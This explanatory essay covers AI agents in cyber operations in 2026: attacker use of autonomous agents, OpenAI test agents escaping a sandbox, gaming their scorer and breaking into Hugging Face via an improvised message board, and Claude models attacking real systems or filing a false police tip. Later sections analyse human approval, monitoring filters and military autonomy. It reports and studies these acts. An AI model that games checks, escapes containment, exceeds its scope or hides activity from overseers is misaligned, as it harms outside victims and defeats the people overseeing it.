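In the same month, someone used an AI agent to spy on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The security company Hunt.io and a researcher, Bob Diachenko, found the operation while it was still running because the attackers had left their files publicly accessible. Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* reports that three directories on a server in Hong Kong, holding nearly 600 files, were exposed between 9 and 13 July. According to The Record, the files included stolen credentials and the agent's logs.

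The human operator had picked the ministry and already had access to several of its internal systems, though the investigators couldn't establish how the first break-in happened. Much of the later work appears to have gone through Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The operator ran it in what users call "YOLO mode", in which it executes commands without waiting for approval. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Thailand* therefore describes unattended activity after the initial compromise, not an AI system hacking the ministry by itself.

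Hermes is a harness, so whether it refuses an order depends mainly on the model its user connects to it. The operator had turned off human review of commands before they ran, so only the model could have objected to one.

Carelessness exposed the operation. Hunt.io's discovery led to a warning to Thailand's cyber security agencies on 15 July, according to the security company Rescana. Rescana says that technical clues point to a Chinese-speaking operator but that nobody has confirmed who it was.

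Hermes was also used in a larger attack in Taiwan. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an operator combined it with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, in a system that could coordinate up to eight agents in parallel. The intrusion spread from its first foothold to the national nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and a government email system. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without publicly blaming a state. Some criminals once avoided such targets, as ALPHV's old rule against attacking critical infrastructure shows, although state spies seldom have. An agent that spreads through connected systems may reach a nuclear regulator without anyone having considered whether it should.

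### exploit_agent

As of September 2026, Google's threat researchers had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes one, which the researchers found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran without human involvement at any stage of the intrusion.

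The system combined several AI agents that looked for flaws software makers had recently fixed, wrote attacks on computers that hadn't yet installed the fixes, and carried them out. Data from victims was on the same server, so at least some of the attacks had apparently worked. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

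People were involved before the attacks began. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, mentions a comment in Russian with setup instructions on where to enter the keys the system needed. The data also suggested that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person therefore probably chose the kind of victim, and the software may have selected specific sites based on which were vulnerable.

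Otto doesn't mention any refusals or say what stopped the system, if anything did. The operator had connected it both to leading commercial models and to models running on local hardware. This would make sense for someone who expected refusals, because a local model can take over a task that a commercial one declines, and it doesn't depend on an account that a company could close. But the operator might equally have done it to save money.

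Riley reports that systems like this one leave many traces when they run unrestricted, which makes them easier for defenders to detect. A cautious human spy might have attacked fewer sites to avoid attention. By using an AI instead, the operator gave up some of the restraint that comes from a person's fear of being caught, as well as any that comes from conscience.

The competing claims to be "first" conflict less than they appear to, because each refers to a different degree of human involvement. Anthropic described a campaign in which people still made a few important decisions. Sysdig meant that a model had carried out every stage after people chose the victim, and Google meant that no person directed the intrusion. Over a year, attackers made their decisions earlier and in more general terms, but all three operations still began because a person wanted them.

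### A missing conscience or a bad intention

The user's intention is usually enough to assign blame. Someone who sends ransomware into a stranger's network is not excused because the software failed to refuse. Happe and colleagues compare the user to an employer or client who is liable for an agent, and who therefore remains responsible for the foreseeable actions of a system to which he has delegated authority. Expel reaches the same conclusion about JadePuffer.

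A harmful act can require both a person who wants it done and a person or model willing to do it, so a model's refusal can sometimes prevent it. If the model had reliably refused, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign could probably have continued with human hackers, although against fewer targets. With a model that refused, JadePuffer's operator might have been unable to carry out the attack at all, if Expel's analyst is right about his lack of skill. Refusals therefore matter most against people who want to do harm but lack the ability. Happe and colleagues' "capability-ethics gap" concerns the same people.

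An AI system's refusal protects the victim only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. An attacker needs only one model that complies, and he can keep an open-weight one on his own computer.

A conscience might not have helped in the 2025 campaign. Claude had a false account of its employer and saw the work only in small pieces. A scrupulous junior employee in the same position might have done the work too, believing that the targets had agreed to it. Happe and colleagues note that philosophers traditionally require both freedom and an understanding of what one is doing for moral responsibility. Claude lacked that understanding, whether or not it had freedom. It needed a way to check whether the targets had given permission, such as a signed authorisation that the harness could verify.

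A person would have had more chances to detect the lie over a longer job. An employee who spends weeks on "defensive tests" may wonder why the client never calls, or why the stolen customer records are going to a server abroad, and employees discuss such things with each other. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has much less reason to become suspicious, unless someone designs it to track the whole operation and report what doesn't fit.

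The bad intention behind an order and the AI's lack of a conscience are not fully independent. Köbis and colleagues found that people who could set a goal for a machine reporting dice rolls asked for dishonesty, though most of them would have reported the rolls honestly themselves. The same may be true of an officer or a company that would never tell an employee to open patients' records but will tell an AI agent to find a password. In such a case, the bad intention arises partly because people can give the machine an order without spelling out the harm it involves.

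The operator of exploit_agent didn't need to have any particular victim in mind. Tinker at least found out afterwards whom his gang had hurt, but an operator whose software attacks any French website that hasn't installed an update may never learn who runs those sites. Even if he were as sentimental as tinker, that wouldn't protect a given school or newspaper, because the software chooses its targets without him and may take no account of who they are.

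## Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had wanted them to. They were taking a test of their hacking skill and broke in to cheat on it. Whoever ran exploit_agent wanted to break into websites, even if he didn't care whose, but no user's bad intention explains an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so the cause must lie in the agents or in their circumstances.

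### A hacking test and its warning signs

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack, then prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed it to use only that flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to the internet, to contain the agents, but they could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

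METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with reduced safeguards.

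There had been signs of trouble for two months. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get round the block on internet access because it needed documents linked in its spreadsheet exercise. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Within a day, other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

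On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the alert to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the server and it failed. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although some of their colleagues had seen it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

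### The attack on Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave messages and reached the internet again. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, by METR's count, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 10 July, an agent found publicly visible login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them for the other agents. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

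The agents ran code on 41 production servers. They took passwords and keys, four private code repositories, some internal data and users' private files. They also broke into another company's customer application and used it as a base.

The attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then breaking into the company's internal systems. They connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

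### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks and unplanned communication between agents. The research model had scored well in training in ways its developers hadn't intended. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward, so training made this behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the practice website offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

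A pass-or-fail reward can train AI agents to break rules. When a task can't be completed in the intended way, only agents that break the rules can earn the reward, and training reinforces whatever they did.

According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the flaw the task specifies. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

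The agents had no obvious way to go back to whoever set an impossible assignment, as a person usually can. One agent found leaked credentials, wondered whether it could notify anybody, and noted that there was "No user". Something similar happened at Anthropic in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task during a hacking exercise and then broke into outside systems, as Anthropic disclosed in September. A way to report an impossible task and stop might have prevented some of this, although a model trained to persist might not have used it.

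Communication let agents that had been cheating individually work together. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they went on to cooperate through channels they improvised. One agent's discovery could then reach hundreds of others. Agents on the board also put something like peer pressure on each other. Some persuaded others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, and one told a reluctant agent to "please honor commit". When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them joined in.

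OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them because they believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain clues.

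OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they overestimated how closely OpenAI was watching. The Black Basta gang gave Ascension its files back, apparently in part because it feared the police, whereas the agents treated the check they expected as another obstacle.

### What the agents knew

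The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and many recognised that they were crossing a limit. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this recognition, but often found it. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment.

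Recognizing an ethical problem seldom changed what the agents did. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another had obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It didn't do so because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

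That veto is strange because a polite email would have done much less harm than the break-in. The agents seem to have reacted to a familiar forbidden category instead of weighing the damage. Similarly, an agent might avoid a folder labelled "patients" but copy the same records from "export_04". People can be inconsistent in the same way. Conti's members gave the Irish health service the decryption key while still threatening to publish its data.

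No agent told a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others raised the problem on the message board. The agents were copies of two models, so their choices were far from independent. If 700 people had each independently had a 1 percent chance of telling someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about one in a thousand. Project Raven and Conti both had members who turned against them, partly because people differ, and a team of copies may have no such member.

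The agents showed something like loyalty to each other. Some gave up their chance of passing so that the "collective" could learn from their failure, and the one pressed to keep its promise cited fairness. Whatever was going on inside them, they gave weight to other agents' interests but very little to Hugging Face's.

The details may be unreliable. METR had roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read them. METR noticed that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, so it may have made their reasoning look more charitable than it was.

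### Claude and the open internet

OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, someone had left the connection open by mistake. In each exercise, a Claude model was told to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was wrongly told that it had no internet access.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first treated this as an honest mistake, but changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely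 to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The first resembles Bandura's moral disengagement, since a belief that the victims aren't real removes the reason to stop. For the belief to have this effect, the model only had to have learned to favour conclusions that let it continue, and didn't have to feel guilty.

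Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

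Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents (seven runs) at this level of severity. Most of those transcripts gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anybody, so the search doesn't show how rare such attacks are when a model has both. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

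### A false tip to the police

Models have also taken unwanted actions when nobody had asked them to hack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

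On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about the case. It wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and that no one investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They also said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

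Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out filling in forms. This is McDowell's problem with codes of conduct, because whoever wrote the list could not foresee every page the model would visit. A person with the same instructions would probably have skipped this page, knowing that a detective might act on the tip. The model might well have said so too if asked. Nothing obvious pushed it towards the lie, such as an impossible task or other agents urging it on.

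### Lower rates in tests, and models that suspect a test

Newer Claude models behave better in tests. Anthropic built simulations that recreate parts of its own incidents and OpenAI's. Some tasks could not be finished without probing or escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to leave its sandbox or act against outsiders. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

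These rates depend heavily on the setting. Mythos 5 scored 80 percent in this simulation but 21 percent in the AI Security Institute's exercise. The two tests counted different acts under different temptations, so neither figure is the model's general rate of misbehaviour.

Such figures are even harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card, a report that Anthropic issued with Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder, because the model often said it recognised them as tests. The company expected that the model also recognised them when it didn't say so.

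Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of its runs, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't. The test then measures

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

In an invented example, a model is suspicious in 95 percent of runs (*s* = 0.95), and the measured rate of misbehavior across all runs is 3 percent. The rate when the model suspects nothing, *b*, could be anywhere from close to zero to 60 percent. It would be 60 percent if the model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, because 0.03 divided by 0.05 is 0.6. A low measured rate can therefore be very weak evidence of how a model behaves when it suspects nothing.

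A model that suspects a test can also look worse than it is. It has reason to behave well if it thinks its ethics are being graded, but less reason to hold back if it thinks the victims are imaginary. In the simulated PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their 30 percent rate may overstate how often they would do the same to real people.

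### A missing moral sense or ordinary faults

One explanation of these incidents is that the models lack a moral sense, so nothing in them prevents harm when harm is useful. The other is that engineers gave them badly designed goals and ran them in containers that didn't fully isolate them, as can happen with any software.

Ordinary faults are a good explanation for why OpenAI's agents looked for a way out. Nearly all the tasks they discussed were ones no model had solved, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from one of its commercial products, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI also believes the monitors on those products would have caught the intrusion. Anthropic says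 its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that no model pursued any goal beyond its assigned exercise.

They explain less well why recognising a limit made so little difference. Haiku 4.5 apparently failed to notice that an invented witness did not belong in a murder inquiry, but Mythos 5 noticed signs of real victims and gave them almost no weight. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noticed that they had no permission, said so and carried on. In most of these cases the systems did not lack moral knowledge, which fits Zhu and Lazar's finding that models know more than they use.

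The two explanations also overlap. Training that rewards success by forbidden routes would weaken whatever restraint a model had, so a fault in the goals can produce a model that behaves as if it had no moral sense. If the models give outsiders almost no weight, repairing the tasks and the containers will not be enough, because similar attacks will recur whenever a new task makes harm useful. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack doubt that better security alone will prevent more attacks.

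Experiments could help separate the explanations by giving agents the same impossible task, reward and prohibition, and changing only who would suffer. The system outside the sandbox could hold practice data in one version and a clinic's records in the other. If agents broke into the practice system 40 percent of the time and the clinic's 5 percent, their goals would be faulty but they would be giving the patients some weight. If both rates were 40 percent, it would be hard to find any sign of concern. Anthropic's reruns come close to this experiment. The results look bad for Mythos 5, whose conduct hardly changed as the victims became more plausible, and better for Opus 4.7, which responded to signs that it lacked permission.

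Researchers could also let agents report that a task is impossible, or that other agents are attacking someone, without lowering their scores. If nearly all the agents used this option, the agents' silence in OpenAI's test would look like a fault in the test's design. If they ignored it and went on attacking, better-designed tasks would be unlikely to solve the problem.

Both experiments work only if the agents don't detect that the clinic is fake. Real incidents avoid this problem because nobody staged them. The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated for the "motives" behind them. Investigators can then replay the record with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, but the replay is a simulation, and a model may detect that too.

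## Human approval of actions taken at machine speed

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they had no permission to do so and carried on. The obvious remedy is to have a person decide whether an agent may act, and this is the most common proposal for keeping ethical judgement in AI cyber operations. How well it works depends on when the person decides and what the agent does when the person has not responded.

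### When the person decides

An intelligence service that wants a ministry's email from a server that also holds a clinic's records could put a human in the loop, requiring an officer to approve each action the agent proposes. If she doesn't respond, the agent does nothing. She can use her judgement at every step, including when the agent asks to open a patient's file, but only if she can tell what she is approving. A request to read "export_04" doesn't show her that the file contains patient records. The agent usually writes the explanation that comes with the request, so she may be judging only its description of the action.

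With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval while the officer watches and can stop it. If she falls asleep, the agent still reads the files. Her judgement matters only if she notices a problem in time. If the agent acts every six seconds, it will take ten more actions in the minute she spends working out what the first one was. People may still decide not to intervene when they have enough time. When an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents that had taken over a server, the staff had time to investigate and still saw no need to stop the test.

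The officer could also approve only the mission, deciding beforehand whether the ministry is a fair target, what the agent may touch and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, and then let the agent run. Britain's National Cyber Force also makes many of its ethical judgements at this stage, but people carry out the approved plan and can still object halfway through. An agent's training and harness determine how it handles anything the officer failed to foresee. Approving only a goal may also affect the officer. In dice experiments by Köbis and his colleagues, people were far less honest when they set a goal for a machine than when they reported the rolls themselves.

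Real operations mix these arrangements. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, people made a few important decisions and left the rest to Claude. Whoever spied on Thailand's finance ministry had turned approvals off.

### Reviewing 600 actions an hour

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes the basic trade-off. The operation loses the benefit of autonomy if a person has to verify every action, but errors build up unnoticed if the person verifies too rarely.

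An invented example shows how steep the trade-off can be. An agent proposes 600 actions an hour, of which 1 percent, or six, are harmful. A reviewer spends two minutes on each action she checks, so she checks 30 an hour, and she catches 90 percent of the harmful ones she sees. The agent carries out the rest unreviewed. If she picks actions at random, she sees one in twenty, and the number of harmful actions she stops is

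6 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Now suppose that a filter chooses the 30 actions for her, and that its choice includes 80 percent of the harmful ones. She stops

6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 4.32.

The service could instead make the agent wait for her every time, or hire 19 more reviewers:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions stopped, of 6 | Harmful actions that go ahead | Time for 600 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random choice | 0.27 | 5.73 | 1 hour |
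| One reviewer, with filter | 4.32 | 1.68 | 1 hour |
| One reviewer checks everything | 5.4 | 0.6 | 20 hours |
| Twenty reviewers check everything | 5.4 | 0.6 | 1 hour |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement at full speed. Without it, even a perfect reviewer would stop only 0.3 harmful actions an hour, so better training for the reviewer would make almost no difference. The filter is the first check for actions that might be harmful, so its designers have to specify in advance what harm looks like, as does a developer who wants to penalise harm in training.

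The 80 percent figure is therefore the one to doubt. Happe and colleagues cite research on malicious code hidden in software patches, in which automated defences detected only about 62 percent of attacks. That is a different task, but if the filter caught harmful actions at the same rate, the reviewer would stop 3.35 of them instead of 4.32. An agent that had learned what the filter looks for could lower the rate much further. If the filter selected less than 5 percent of the harmful actions, the reviewer would do better to pick actions at random.

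A filter built from a language model may also share the agent's blind spots, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to when METR used it to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. As a precaution, the reviewer could check a few random actions along with those the filter flags, to estimate what it misses. But in this example only about one unflagged action in 500 is harmful, so at five random checks an hour she would need about 100 hours to see one.

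Dotterrer and colleagues want agents to flag their low-confidence decisions for review. This depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so it would not have helped with Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation while it broke into a real company's database.

The calculation also counts each action as harmful or harmless on its own, and counts all harmful actions as equally bad. The group behind the 2025 campaign gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless, so a reviewer who saw 30 of them out of order might have approved them all.

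### Reviewers who trust the machine

The 90 percent assumed for the reviewer is probably too high as well. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when these contradict their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Happe and colleagues warn that operators who defer to a model could approve destructive operations their approval was meant to prevent. If the reviewer let through half of the harmful actions she would otherwise have caught, she would stop 2.16 an hour even with the good filter.

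The reviewer may pay less attention when she rarely finds a harmful action, so a safer agent can make her worse at catching the ones that remain. With the filter, about five of the 30 actions she checks each hour are harmful, compared with roughly one every three hours without it. If the agent were much safer, and only one action in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer checking at random would see one about every 333 hours, or eight working weeks. By then she would have clicked "approve" some 10,000 times without anything going wrong.

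Dotterrer and colleagues report research in which too much explanation overloaded the people who had to use it, so adding more does not always help. They also report that people trust an AI system significantly more when its designers give it a concept of the team's ethical code. They count this trust as a benefit, which it is if the system follows the code. But language models often describe moral principles better than they act on them, so an agent that talks well about ethics may get less scrutiny than it needs.

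Too many reports can overwhelm even careful reviewers, as the maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking program, found. Happe and colleagues describe how people used language models to send the project plausible but false reports of security flaws. The share of valid reports fell from about 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, while the number of reports reached a record. The models produced a report in seconds, but checking it could take the maintainers hours. Forms, reputation scores and attempts to detect AI-written text didn't help much, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. The reports later became much better, but checking the good ones still took the maintainers several hours a day.

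Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge what they see. Happe and colleagues note that studies have found doctors who rely on AI diagnosis can become worse at diagnosing independently. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated system had usually done its work by hand, but later ones would not have. In cyber security, agents are taking over the scanning and log analysis that beginners used to learn on. An officer who has never broken into a network may not recognise that a routine-looking command will take down a hospital's booking system.

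Most of this evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much a cyber reviewer's accuracy would fall, but it is fairly clear that it would. The problem matters more over the years, because an organisation that adopts human approval today relies on reviewers who learned the job before agents did it.

### Accidents and intentions

Even an alert and skilled reviewer applies only her own standards. This is why Happe and colleagues call human approval "a safety measure, not a security one". It can stop an agent from accidentally moving from a client's network into someone else's, but it can't stop a criminal who intends to attack that other network. JadePuffer's ransomware would have been no less harmful if its owner had confirmed each command.

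The point applies to states too. If the charges over NotPetya are true, the officers responsible celebrated the damage, and requiring their approval would have protected nobody. An approver who shares the team's commander and deadline mostly adds a record of who approved the action. Someone outside the team, who doesn't need the operation to succeed and can't be dismissed for blocking it, could add a restraint that the team lacks.

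Human approval is also easy to give up. Happe and colleagues expect companies to prefer fully autonomous tools. They add that interactive tools already weaken oversight, because handing over one task may set off many steps the user doesn't see.

### The US Army's agents

The US Army has been unusually open about how it supervises its agents. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, created Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August it had 17 agent-based teams searching the Defense Department's network every day, and other agents acting as attackers in exercises. On 19 August the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that people were responsible for all risk and that he had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according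 to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

He was describing what the command did "right now, today", and he explained how that would change. In October he said that the command based its guardrails on what human operators had learned and meant to "incrementally reduce" those guardrails as the agents improved (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

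Eubank also said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop", but he seems to use the term loosely. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that soldiers watch the agents perform routine tasks and that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. That sounds more like supervision than approval of each action. Eubank told the same audience that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent could do about three months of the officer's work between daily check-ins.

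Lawrence quotes him as saying that none of the agents had "strayed" so far. This is mildly encouraging, but the task force was only six months old, its agents had narrow jobs, and Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its own worst incidents.

### Project Griffin and the confidence threshold

The Army's Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot, would give defensive agents more freedom. The Army wants them to read data from its network sensors and respond to attacks faster than a person can. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*.

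DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the Army's August request for agents with seven kinds of response, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly the system may respond, and they could halt pending actions, reverse earlier ones and consult a full record. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

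A threshold looks like a technical setting, but it contains an ethical judgement. Let *p* be the probability that some suspicious traffic is an attack. Blocking the traffic prevents harm *A* if it is an attack, and causes harm *W* if it isn't. On average, blocking does more good than harm when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*A* + *W*).

If wrongly cutting off a machine would do as much harm as the attack, the agent should act once an attack is more likely than not. If the machine runs a military hospital's pharmacy, and wrongly cutting it off would do nine times as much harm as the attack, the agent should wait until it is 90 percent sure. An administrator who sets the same threshold for both machines treats the pharmacy as no more important than the other machine. A 90 percent threshold works only if the agent is right about 90 percent of the time when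 it reports 90 percent confidence.

This is mission approval on a smaller scale. A person weighs the harms once for a whole class of cases, and the software applies that decision thousands of times. That seems reasonable for a temporary block on the Army's own network, where a mistake would mostly harm the Army and the Army can undo it.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The same command is planning an offensive programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, that would leave much less room for human involvement. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described the programme in October, based on documents that Army Cyber Command had sent to possible contractors. AI agents would move through an adversary's networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing" targets.

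According to the event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). In one example from the Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Neutralising a target could mean disabling a threat, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Companies submitted 65 papers, and on 8 October the Army picked one bid without naming the bidder. The Army planned a prototype for about 23 November, according to its slides.

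The documents mention "predefined triggers" that would determine what to attack and where, and also call for "Self-Directed Behavior", according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's article. The agents would report back as little as possible, hide the messages they did send and effectively destroy themselves when finished. Army Cyber Command didn't answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage.

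An officer can't approve or stop the actions of an agent on a disconnected network, because no message gets through. On a connected network, defenders might notice each request for approval. This largely limits officers to approving the mission in advance, with triggers similar to Stuxnet's check for its target. That check still worked after Stuxnet's operators lost contact with it, but Stuxnet had a fixed set of behaviours. An agent that chooses its own route could satisfy the trigger and still do harm on the way to its target.

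Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked The Intercept whether an agent might pass through an American water utility, because the adversary had set up its control servers there, and take down the utility too. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation objected instead that current AI lacks the deep knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. Recent incidents only partly support him. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have missed what was wrong with inventing a murder witness, but many of the agents at OpenAI recognised that they were out of bounds.

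Eubank's statements concerned agents already in use, so none of this contradicts them. ECHOTRIBBLE was still a plan, and the contract could yet require tighter control. But his assurance that people hold all the risk can't be read as a promise about what the command will field next.

### The case for letting agents act alone

The Army's argument for more autonomy starts with defence. In late April 2026 it ran a half-day wargame with executives from 14 technology companies. The scenario was a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Eubank said afterwards that telling somebody to "patch faster" was unrealistic in such a situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Pugh suggested that the degree of human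 involvement might vary, with a "different risk appetite" in a conflict. Eubank's staff began to draw up a scale of acceptable risk. He told reporters that if AI only assisted people, the Army would be further behind than it believed, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

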